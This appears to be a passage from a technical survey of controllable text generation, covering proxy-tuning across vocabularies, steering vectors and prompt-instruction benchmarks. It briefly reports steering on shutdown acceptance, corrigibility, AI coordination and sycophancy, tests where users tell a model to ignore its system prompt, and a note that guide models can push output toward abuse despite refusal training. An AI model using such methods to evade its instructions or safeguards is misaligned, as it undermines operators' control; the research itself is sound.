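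Matching the entries by their text doesn't solve the problem, because the two models can split the same word differently. To write "unhappy", the first model puts its probability on "un", while the second puts it on "unh". The second vocabulary may also contain "un", but only for words such as "untie", so a low score for "un" doesn't mean "unhappy" is unlikely. Once the program has chosen "un", the second model has to continue from a split that didn't occur in its training data.

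The effect is large even within a single model. The tokenizer of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, splits "Hello world" into "Hello" and " world". The model can also be given the same text in an unnatural split, as "Hello", " wor" and "ld". Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, measured the 1B version's predictions for both splits. After "Hello", it gave " world" a probability of 0.03. After "Hello" and " wor", it gave "ld" only 0.0005, although almost nothing else makes sense there. In the model's training data, " world" was always one token, so "ld" never followed " wor".

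### Ways around the mismatch

The simplest solution is to take the guide from the same family as the base model, which Deng and Raffel recommend after their results on LLaMA. This adds no computation during generation, but it only works if the base model's family includes a small model. RAD can work across vocabularies because its reward model reads text and can retokenize each candidate with its own tokenizer. However, this distorts the scores, which probably weakened RAD's control of LLaMA.

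Another approach has every model predict the next byte instead of the next token. Computers store text as bytes, of which there are only 256 kinds, and an ordinary English letter takes one. The models' scores can then be compared directly, whatever their original vocabularies were. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) does this without retraining. At an average of four bytes per token, it needs four predictions where ordinary generation needs one. The method uses bytes because they are easier to work with, although according to the paper, the largest set of tokens shared by all the models would be faster.

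Hayase and colleagues made the conversion much cheaper with a method called ByteSampler. If the text so far ends in "hypot", the program lists the token sequences that could produce it, allowing only the last token to run past the end. It discards sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, then adds up the probabilities of the rest according to their next letter. In an invented example, three sequences remain:

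| Token sequence | Probability | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| "hypothesis" | 0.03 | h |
| "hyp", "othermia" | 0.01 | h |
| "hyp", "otenuse" | 0.01 | e |

The next letter is therefore "h" with probability 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 and "e" with probability 0.2. The list stays short because the way a text splits into tokens is uncertain only near its end. To handle text that ends mid-word, ByteSampler processed an average of 0.72 more tokens than plain tokenization on 100-character strings. An earlier exact method without this pruning would have needed about $10^{30}$ tokens.

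The conversion loses almost no quality, but it slows generation. On English text, OLMo 2 scored 0.87 bits per character with ByteSampler and 0.85 with its normal tokens, where lower is better. English tokens average about 4.5 characters, so writing the equivalent of one token takes four or five rounds, and in proxy-tuning each round involves three models. The method from *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* took 2.7 times as long as ByteSampler to write the same amount. ByteSampler supports only tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent neighboring pieces of text. Most current open models use this type of tokenizer.

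With ByteSampler, Hayase and colleagues proxy-tuned the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of OLMo 2 1B, which has a different vocabulary:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Llama, proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, open-ended instructions | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

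Arithmetic and exam scores rose far above those of either model alone. On open-ended instructions, the combination did no better than the small tuned model, which fits Mitchell and colleagues' finding that helpfulness depends more on the scale of fine-tuning. The experiment shows that the effects of training one small pair can transfer to an unrelated model. Because the same pair would work for other base models, Hayase and colleagues suggest using it to test a training recipe on many models without training each one.

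### What commercial services allow

Outsiders can't use a guide if the service reveals too little about the base model. By the time Liu, Han and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's API returned only five log probabilities per step, down from the 100 that DExperts and GeDi had used with GPT-3. It also began a new reply with every request, so a program could no longer choose a token and have the model continue from it.

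That left only tasks with a one-token answer. Liu, Han and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about news from after GPT-3.5's training data ended, where the model only had to choose a letter from A to D. Using only these letters also avoided the mismatch with Llama 2's vocabulary. The guides raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the expert reached 37.2% alone, so a weaker model can still help a stronger one. But the expert had been further trained on articles retrieved for the test questions themselves, so the gain is a best case.

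A service that lets users continue a partial reply would still limit control if it returned probabilities for only a few tokens, because the guides could only reorder those tokens. When Liu, Han and colleagues proxy-tuned Llama 2 for arithmetic, more than 99.7% of the answers ended in the expert's unusual format, with four hash symbols before the result. An untuned model gives those symbols a very low probability, so they would rarely appear among the top five tokens. ByteSampler needs even more of the probabilities, since it adds them up over many tokens and several possible splits of the text.

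If a service returns only text, these token-level methods don't work. Users can still request several responses and keep the one their own reward model scores highest, as in best-of-16 sampling. This needs no shared vocabulary and did well in the comparison with GPT-4, but the user pays for every discarded response.

Liu, Han and colleagues urge companies to share output probabilities, which would let customers adapt a model while its weights stay private. Without those probabilities, small guides can fully control only models that people can run themselves. Apart from the GPT-3.5 test, all the experiments with proxy-tuning, emulated fine-tuning, RAD and GenARM used such models. Anyone who has the weights could also fine-tune the model directly, but a guide takes less compute to train, and users can change the strength of its control at any time and reuse it on another model.

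## Steering vectors: control from a few contrasting examples

Self-debiasing and PREADD run the base model under two prompts for every token they generate. With a steering vector, the developer makes that comparison once, in advance. The developer runs the model on contrasting texts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and subtracts the average internal activations for one set from those for the other. The difference is the steering vector, which the program adds to the model's activations during generation. Generation needs neither a guide nor a second pass, and the contrasting texts can be as short as one word each.

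### From contrasting texts to a vector

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In GPT-2 XL the list has 1,600 numbers. Let $a_\ell(x)$ be the list at layer $\ell$ for a text $x$, taken at one token or averaged over several. With $N$ texts $x_i^+$ that have the attribute and $N$ texts $x_i^-$ that lack it, the steering vector is

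$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[a_\ell(x_i^+) - a_\ell(x_i^-)\big]$$

During generation, the program adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at that layer. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the control strength, and a negative value steers away from the attribute.

In an invented example, the residual stream has only two numbers, and the model reads a cheerful and a gloomy answer to each of two questions:

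| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful answer | (5, 1) | (3, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Gloomy answer | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Difference | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |

The second number depends on the question, so it cancels, as film vocabulary did in GeDi. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation of (2, 7) becomes (3.5, 7).

The vector's effect depends on the layer where it is added. Adding it after the last layer would change each token's logit by nearly the same amount at every position, much as a fixed list of favored words would. In a middle layer, the remaining layers can combine the change with the rest of the text. PPLM also changed hidden states, but it had to compute a new change for every token.

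### Activation addition: one pair of prompts

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built each vector from a single pair of short prompts. Their method, activation addition, subtracts the activations for, for example, "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the difference to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. After "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL raised the share of continuations containing a wedding word from about 2% to more than 90%. A wedding vector hardly affected the model's answers to nearly 30,000 general-knowledge prompts.

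Toxicity was harder to control. Activation addition lowered OPT-6.7B's average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 on random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Turner and colleagues report that this beats PREADD's 0.122, but the ranking is unreliable. They copied PREADD's score from Pei and colleagues, whose uncontrolled OPT had scored 0.152, so PREADD reduced toxicity by 20% and activation addition by 16%. The two teams also sampled text differently and queried Perspective at different times.

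The printed examples show the method at its best, because Turner and colleagues tried several prompt pairs to find ones that worked and chose the best of three continuations.

### Contrastive activation addition: hundreds of pairs

A single pair of prompts also differs in ways unrelated to the attribute. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses 290 to 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviors to average out this noise. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the behavior and the other with a letter that doesn't. The method records the activations at the answer letter and adds the average difference at every position after the user's prompt.

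They compared the vectors with system prompts on Llama 2 13B Chat. The table gives the average probability of the matching answer on 50 new questions per behavior:

| Behavior | No control | Vector | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to be corrected | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Acceptance of shutdown | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
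| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The vector beat the system prompt on four behaviors, and using both together beat the prompt alone on five. But the prompts were weak, at about a sentence each. The one for sycophancy only described an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have had a stronger effect.

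Fine-tuning on the same questions also had a larger effect than the vector on five of the seven behaviors in free-text answers from the 7B model. It failed on sycophancy, where training on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to open conversation. A vector took about five minutes to compute on one graphics card, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the vectors do little harm to general ability, but their measurements leave some doubt. They used 570 MMLU exam questions, each reduced to two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.50. The 13B model scored 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. The lowest score came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. Steering more strongly also visibly damaged the text.

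### Persona vectors: a model writes the examples

Contrastive activation addition requires someone to supply suitable questions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated this step for character traits such as sycophancy and called the resulting vectors persona vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reran the code and describe the procedure in *Steer Like the LLM*. For each trait, the pipeline generates 20 questions for building the vector, along with five instructions that bring out the trait and five that bring out its opposite. The model to be steered answers every question ten times under every instruction, which gives 1,000 answers under each set of instructions.

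Another language model then scores the answers and discards those that are incoherent or don't follow their instruction. The program averages the activations over the remaining answers of each kind and subtracts one average from the other. The instruction serves as the label, so nobody has to label answers by hand. This comes close to zero-shot control, although the method does use labelled examples. Like PREADD, it requires a model that can display the trait when prompted, since otherwise the model won't produce usable examples.

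The same method works for many traits, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied it to 53 of them in open models. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested stylistic traits on two models and found that bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest to produce, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Some vectors had almost no effect or made the text incoherent, even at the best layer and strength.

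Heyman and Vandeputte also compared persona vectors with prompts. They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and adjusted each vector's strength until the text was as coherent as prompted text. A judge model then scored how clearly the trait appeared, out of 100:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
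| Trained vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At equal coherence, the original persona vectors were far weaker than prompts. Allowing coherence to fall to 80 out of 100 raised their scores to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8.

One reason is that a persona vector pushes equally hard at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much a prompt changes the activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. CAT-PAW had dealt with a similar problem in DExperts by varying the control strength. Their own method calculates the strength from the current activation:

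$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; h \cdot w + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to apply it. Training adjusts all three so that the steered activations resemble those a successful prompt would produce. Varying the strength raised the trait score by 9 to 25 points over an equally trained constant vector when only one layer was steered. It made little difference when every layer was steered, perhaps because later layers can redistribute the effect of a constant vector.

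### AxBench: 500 concepts against prompts and fine-tuning

Most early tests covered a few behaviors and compared steering vectors with short prompts or with no prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, testing 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to split activations into many separate features. Another program had already given each feature a short description, such as "terms related to apple trees".

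Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contain the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. In the test, the model has to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A judge model gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for presence of the concept ($s_c$), relevance to the instruction ($s_i$) and fluency ($s_f$), and the final score is the harmonic mean:

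$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the combined score zero. A vector therefore can't score well if the model's output repeats the concept but doesn't address the question.

| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
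| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

LoRA and LoReFT are light forms of fine-tuning that train small additions to the weights and activations, respectively. The full fine-tuning results cover only 20 concepts on the smaller model.

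Prompts clearly outperformed steering vectors on the larger model, even though the vectors had an advantage in tuning. For each concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and used the best one on five others, while a language model wrote the prompt. Raising the strength always made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

The difference of averages was nevertheless about as good as any method at *detecting* concepts. When Wu, Arora and colleagues used it to distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it, its average score was 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direction can thus separate two kinds of text but still work poorly for steering.

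The training data may have made this problem worse. In contrastive activation addition, the two texts in a pair differ only in one letter, but AxBench's two sets answer different instructions and come from different models, so their averages probably also differ in subject and writing style, which are unrelated to the concept. This can't be the whole explanation, because persona vectors also fell far behind prompts even though their two sets of answers came from the same model and the same questions.

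### Replies and better vectors

Later researchers objected to how AxBench chose its concepts and features. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the concepts are often very narrow and don't form an organized set. A result about inserting apple trees into unrelated answers is also weak evidence about lowering toxicity, where the model already has many acceptable continuations.

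Sparse autoencoders did better once researchers selected features for steering. Some features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) kept the features with a strong effect on the output and reported nearly three times the original score. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to select and describe features, and came close to LoRA. Both results suggest that poor matching of features to concepts caused much of the original failure, though the second method loses the advantage of working without labels.

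Better training also improved ordinary vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. The training makes the response with the concept more likely when the vector is added, and the response without it more likely when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. With the vector at layer 20, RePS scored 0.606 on the 2B model and 0.892 on the 9B model. On 100 concepts with Gemma 3, it scored 1.230 at 12B and 1.269 at 27B, while prompts scored 1.486 and 1.547. The vector reached 82 or 83% of the prompt's score in all four cases, so the gap did not narrow with model size.

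Vectors have a clearer advantage when a user tries to override the control. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared RePS vectors with system prompts for keeping rule-based features, such as telephone numbers, out of answers while users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On the 27B model, the vector scored 0.734 for suppression, compared with 0.275 for a system prompt in the usual place. As in Mancelle-3B, keeping the control out of the text makes it harder to override. Prompts did better in a separate test on AxBench concepts without an attack, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 for vectors.

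By 2026, trained vectors could beat prompts on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which uses vectors in every layer, scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompts. However, its answers on the 2B model were less relevant. On the 9B model, it followed at most 71.9% of precise formatting instructions, compared with 85.7% for a prompt alone and 93.1% for a prompt combined with a vector.

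### What a steering vector needs

Steering with a vector adds almost no computation during generation. For GPT-2 XL, it takes 1,600 multiplications and additions per token, on top of the roughly 3 billion operations the model already performs. It also doesn't lengthen the prompt, whereas the AxBench prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) averaged 93 tokens.

The developer has to choose which layer to steer and how strongly. Layers around the middle of the model usually work best, and *Persona Matters* (2026) used one layer at about half depth for all traits. The right strength is harder to guess, because the vector has no effect if it is too weak and ruins the text if it is too strong. The developer therefore needs a way to score sample outputs, even when a model has written all the contrasting examples.

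Each model also usually needs its own vector. Models differ in the width of the residual stream, and even two models of equal width may represent cheerfulness in different directions. Closely related models can share vectors, as when Panickssery and colleagues computed them on the untuned Llama 2 7B and used them successfully on its chat version. Steering vectors are less portable than a proxy-tuning pair, which could be reused on an unrelated model, but recomputing a simple vector takes only minutes.

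The strictest requirement for using a steering vector is access to the model's internals while it runs. DExperts and GeDi can work from the probabilities a service returns, but steering adds a vector to the model's activations before the model computes those probabilities. Turner and colleagues note that APIs generally don't allow this. So people who run open models and companies that host closed ones can use steering vectors, while other users of closed models have to rely on prompts.

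## Instructions in the prompt: ConGenBench and tests of newer models

Before instruction tuning, describing the wanted attribute in a prompt gave little control and could have the opposite effect. OPT-6.7B, for example, wrote more toxic text after a statement that the text was not toxic. Instruction tuning changed this because the requests in its training data often name a tone, a topic, a length or an audience. One round of training therefore covers many attributes that would each need a separate guide in GeDi or DExperts, and a user can ask for a new attribute by describing it.

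### Small controllers that took commands

In *PCFG-Based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2023) tried to give small trained controllers the same flexibility. They turned the topic labels of news stories into commands such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." They used a PCFG, a set of rewriting rules with probabilities, to produce many wordings of each command. They then trained two controllers based on GPT-2 Small. The first was GPT-2 fine-tuned to write the story that follows a command. The second, like FUDGE, used a classifier to judge whether the text so far fitted the command and reweight the next tokens.

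To test the controllers on a new attribute, they left one of the four topics out of training and then asked for it. The fine-tuned model wrote on the missing topic 22% of the time, compared with 97% for topics it had seen. The classifier version did so 4% of the time, compared with 93% for topics it had seen. Training on three more news datasets with other topics raised the results on the missing topic to 45% for the fine-tuned model and 7% for the classifier version.

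The classifier did badly partly because its base model had never seen stories on the missing topic either. When Zhang, Glass and He trained the base model on those stories without labels, accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, or from 7% to 42% with the extra datasets.

General instruction tuning has since achieved what these controllers aimed for. The results had already suggested that it might, because the simplest method, fine-tuning the language model on commands, handled new topics best, and its accuracy doubled with a wider range of training topics. Instruction tuning does the same with larger models and far more varied requests. By 2024 the open question was whether specialised control methods still added anything to instruction-tuned models.

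### ConGenBench

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, collected 17 sets of prompts into a test suite called ConGenBench and used some of them to compare nine approaches. Four were specialised control methods: DExperts, FUDGE, NeuroLogic and Air-Decoding. NeuroLogic generates a likely continuation for each candidate token and scores the result, and Air-Decoding is a variant of DExperts. The other five approaches were plain generation, reranking several outputs, prompting with an instruction alone, prompting with an instruction and two examples, and a human writer.

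Some tasks, such as writing an exciting story, had no labelled dataset for training a classifier. Ashok and Póczos therefore had the model to be controlled write three continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts. They used GPT-3.5 to label the continuations, prompting it with two examples and a question such as "is the text exciting as opposed to boring?", and then fine-tuned a smaller model, RoBERTa-large, on these labels. This method can train a classifier from a one-line description, using the kind of text it will judge. However, the classifier's quality depends on GPT-3.5's labels, and a poor classifier would limit the methods that rely on it.

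The instructions were very simple, for example "Continue the text Make the output nontoxic", and nobody tried to improve them. Crowdworkers then rated one output per prompt from 1 to 10 for how well it met the request. There were 50 prompts for each task except world news, which had 20. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B:

| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting | Ironic |
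|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 | 7.91 |
| No control | 6.48 | 7.26 | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 | 6.92 |
| DExperts | 7.22 | 7.39 | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 | not run |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 | not run |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 | not run |
| Instruction | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 | 7.65 |
| Instruction with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 | 7.18 |

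The toxicity and sentiment scores for DExperts and for no control come from Mistral without instruction tuning. All other scores in the table come from the instruction-tuned version.

The plain instruction beat every specialised method on all five tasks where those methods were tested. Air-Decoding, which is not in the table, did worse than the other three on every task. Prompting also beat the specialised methods on toxicity and sentiment with two other 7B models, Falcon and MPT, but those methods were tested only on the versions without instruction tuning.

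The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the size of any one gap. On toxicity, the instruction led NeuroLogic by 0.38 points, while the average standard deviation reported for that task was 0.43. On sensational writing, the instruction led FUDGE by 0.02, and FUDGE scored higher than the instruction with examples added. The specialised methods also had little tuning, since their settings were based on five sample outputs from the sentiment task.

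The instruction scored higher than the human writer on three of the six tasks and close to the human on two more. But the only human writer was the paper's first author, so this shows that a 7B model could match one competent writer on short continuations. A high score for an attribute also doesn't guarantee a sensible text. Asked to continue "And ignorance of them contributes" positively, the model wrote "to the overall quality of life", which sounds cheerful but implies that ignorance is a benefit.

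The human writer had a clear lead only in irony. The examples lowered the score for that style because the model often finished its story, invented another prompt and answered that too. FUDGE and NeuroLogic have no scores because they were too slow. FUDGE took 14 hours to write five stories, and NeuroLogic hadn't finished one after 24 hours.

Requests for an exact form were much harder. A program counted words, sentences and parts of speech in Mistral's continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts:

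| Request | Instruction | NeuroLogic | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 words | 78% | 8% | 2% |
| Exactly 5 words | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| Exactly 10 words | 14% | 9% | 0% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 92% | 100% | 62% |
| Exactly 1 noun | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly 2 verbs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ashok and Póczos report that people can do these tasks almost perfectly. The wording may explain some of the failures, since the published template specifies a number "between" two limits, which is an odd way to request exactly five words. Even so, prompting was usually the best method for word counts, while NeuroLogic usually did better for sentence counts of two or three.

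These 2024 results on models with 7 billion parameters show that by then a specialised method had to beat a one-line instruction to be worth the extra effort.

### How precise a request can be

Prompting also did well in later tests against steering vectors, including AxBench. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* compared the two at three levels of detail. At the first level, the request might be for enthusiasm. The second level specifies how to show it, for example with celebratory emphasis, and the third specifies a marker such as the word "hooray". The scores combine the same three ratings as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. These are the sentiment results for Gemma 2 9B:

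| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |
| Vector from a difference of averages | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |

The vectors controlled general tone about as well as the prompt did, but they did much worse when the task required a particular word. A likely reason is that a vector shifts the whole text in a direction, while a prompt can include the word itself. All three models in this study date from 2024, so it is better evidence about the two kinds of control than about current models.

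### Several constraints at once

Newer models still often fail when a request contains precise formal constraints. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,245 conversations with four to ten user turns. Each conversation contains one to three constraints that a program can check, such as putting a keyword at an exact position or keeping the length within a range. The final response has to meet all of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 48.4% of conversations, and the average was 25.1%. Models released since then may score higher.

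On average, the models succeeded in 33.4% of the conversations with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. The share of individual constraints they met stayed between 33% and 40%. Success therefore fell because extra constraints gave the models more chances to miss one, not because each constraint became harder to meet. If the models had an independent one-in-three chance of meeting each constraint, they would meet all three only about 4% of the time. The actual figure is higher, probably because some conversations are easier than others and some models are stronger.

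The models were much better at requests about meaning and style, such as keeping a persona or writing for a particular audience. A second set of 1,471 tasks contains mostly requirements of this kind, and the models met 90.6% of the individual requirements. But each task has nearly seven requirements on average, so even the best model met all of them in only 76.5% of tasks. A language model checks most of these requirements, and the choice of judge changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

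Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its score on the formal constraints from 22.3% to 37.6%, a larger gain than Xu and colleagues found between the 4B and 27B versions of the model. They suggest that reasoning lets the model plan around the constraints and check them. Reasoning also increased the average output from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, so instructions too can add computation to each response when they are hard to follow.

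### Fifty turns later

An instruction at the start of a conversation becomes an ever smaller part of the text the model is reading. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured the effect in simulated conversations of 50 turns. They took the constraints from real chats, for example "All responses must be snarky", and a judge model checked every reply. Averaged over 11 models, accuracy fell as follows:

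| Constraints | Drop from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% |
| Three, all given at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |

The last figure overstates the effect of length, because the model has one constraint to meet at turn 1 and three at turn 50. The first two may also overstate it, because the program dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, and an instruction from turn 1 could disappear with them. A mixed test avoids this problem by always giving the active constraints within the last 15 turns, but accuracy still fell by 27%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models, lost only 9% in the mixed test but 40% when constraints accumulated.

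Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no decline between four and ten turns, and their models followed early constraints as reliably as recent ones. Ten turns may be too few to show a decline. The tests also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In ComplexIF, another model wrote them in advance, and the tested model wrote only the last one. In SEQUOR, each model continued from its own replies, so a model that stopped being snarky at turn 20 would later have many plain replies to imitate.

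### Control by degree

DExperts, classifier-free guidance and steering vectors all let a user set the strength of control with a number, which can be raised from, say, 1.3 to 1.4. A user who writes an instruction can ask for "slightly funnier" text but can't know how much funnier it will be. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe users going back and forth between requests such as "more concise" and "not that concise".

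One reply is to put the number in the prompt. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters for five levels of an attribute, from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting texts in pairs to rank them, and a rank correlation measured how well that ranking matched the requested order:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

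Here $n$ is the number of levels and $d_i$ is the difference between a text's requested and actual rank. A perfect order scores 1. If two neighbouring levels out of five swap, two of the differences are 1 in size and the score is 0.9.

For a single attribute, the order was often nearly right. When the models wrote arguments, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.95 for humor and 0.98 for persuasiveness, and Llama 3.2 11B scored 0.76 and 0.81. Clarity was much harder to adjust. Gemma scored 0.52 for it and Llama scored −0.02.

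Asking for a second attribute usually weakened control of the first. In stories, Llama's score for humor fell from 0.81 to 0.36 when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness. Qwen3 14B's score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

A model can have a high rank correlation without giving the user fine control, because rank correlation measures only the order of the levels. A model that wrote a serious text at level 0, a very funny one at level 1 and a slightly funnier one at each later level would have a rank correlation of 1.

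The other reply is to keep the instruction and add a multiplier, as PREADD and classifier-free guidance do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built an interface in which a user can select a word in a prompt, such as "funny", and attach a slider that adjusts its strength. The slider changes the next-token probabilities during generation, without any training. They report that it gives stronger and better calibrated control than a number written in the prompt. In a study, 12 participants also came closer to a target style with the interface than with ordinary prompts.

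Equal increases in a multiplier don't necessarily produce equal changes in the text either. In the DExperts sentiment test, the gains shrank as the multiplier grew. Using a multiplier also requires access to the model's probabilities.

### Who else can change the instruction's effect

Mancelle-3B's developers argued that later text can weaken an instruction, and tests of RePS against hostile users confirmed this. SEQUOR adds that control can fade even without an attack.

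The obvious remedy for ordinary drift is to repeat the instruction. Canaverde and colleagues didn't test this, but they did replace an old constraint with a new one. Accuracy returned to about its level at turn 1, even late in the conversation, so a recent instruction evidently still works after dozens of turns. But accuracy then fell faster than it had at the start, which means an operator would have to repeat the instruction often. Repetition is a weaker defence against a hostile user, who can repeat the counter-instruction too.

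An instruction also works only if the developer trained the model to carry it out. A novelist who wants abusive dialogue for a villain may get a refusal or a milder version. A DExperts pair with a negative control strength would push the probabilities towards abuse regardless. Chat training can also interfere with harmless requests. In ConGenBench, when asked to continue "A lot of drivers put a", Mistral replied "Sure, I'd be happy to help."

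### Sampling again with a checker

When a model follows an instruction only some of the time, a program can request several responses and keep one that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, the 12.5% average for three constraints in ComplexIF would give a 66% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. The actual chance is lower, because a model that misinterprets a constraint will probably fail it every time, and one that refuses a request will probably keep refusing.

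Xu and colleagues used this kind of sampling to build their test. A strong model wrote up to eight final responses for each conversation, and they kept only the conversations where at least one response met every constraint. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not how much repeated sampling would help the models they tested.

Reranking in ConGenBench was a weak version of the same idea and did poorly on exact word counts. The model apparently generated the candidates without any instruction, so hardly any had the right length for the checker to select. An instruction that works 12% of the time would produce more candidates of the right length.

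Like best-of-16 sampling, this works with services that return only text. It suits word counts, keywords and formats best, because a short program can check them without error. For tone or humor, the checker has to be a classifier or another language model. In ComplexIF, pairs of judge models gave the same verdict on about 95% of individual requirements. But most responses passed, so the judges would often have agreed by chance, and after correction for this their agreement was only moderate.

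## The methods compared: control, data, access and computing cost

Most of the scores reported for these methods come from teams that tested their own work, with their own prompts, settings and scorer. Lorandi and Belz ran twelve systems, not including Quark, on the same prompts and graded all the outputs the same way. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers in September 2023 and found 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, but only ten had public code and trained models. They dropped two of these because their topics didn't match the others, then added CTRL, PPLM and two chat models, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B.

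### Twelve systems on the same prompts

The test used 7,231 openings of sentences and stories, about 70% of them the neutral web prompts from the DExperts paper. Each system wrote one positive and one negative text for every opening, or one text per topic, and repeated the whole run with three random seeds. Three classifiers then judged whether each text had the requested attribute. The percentages below are averages over the three:

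| System | Base model | Sentiment | Topic | Memory | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | GPT-2 Medium | 92.6% | 84.3% | 6.6 GB | 0.35 s |
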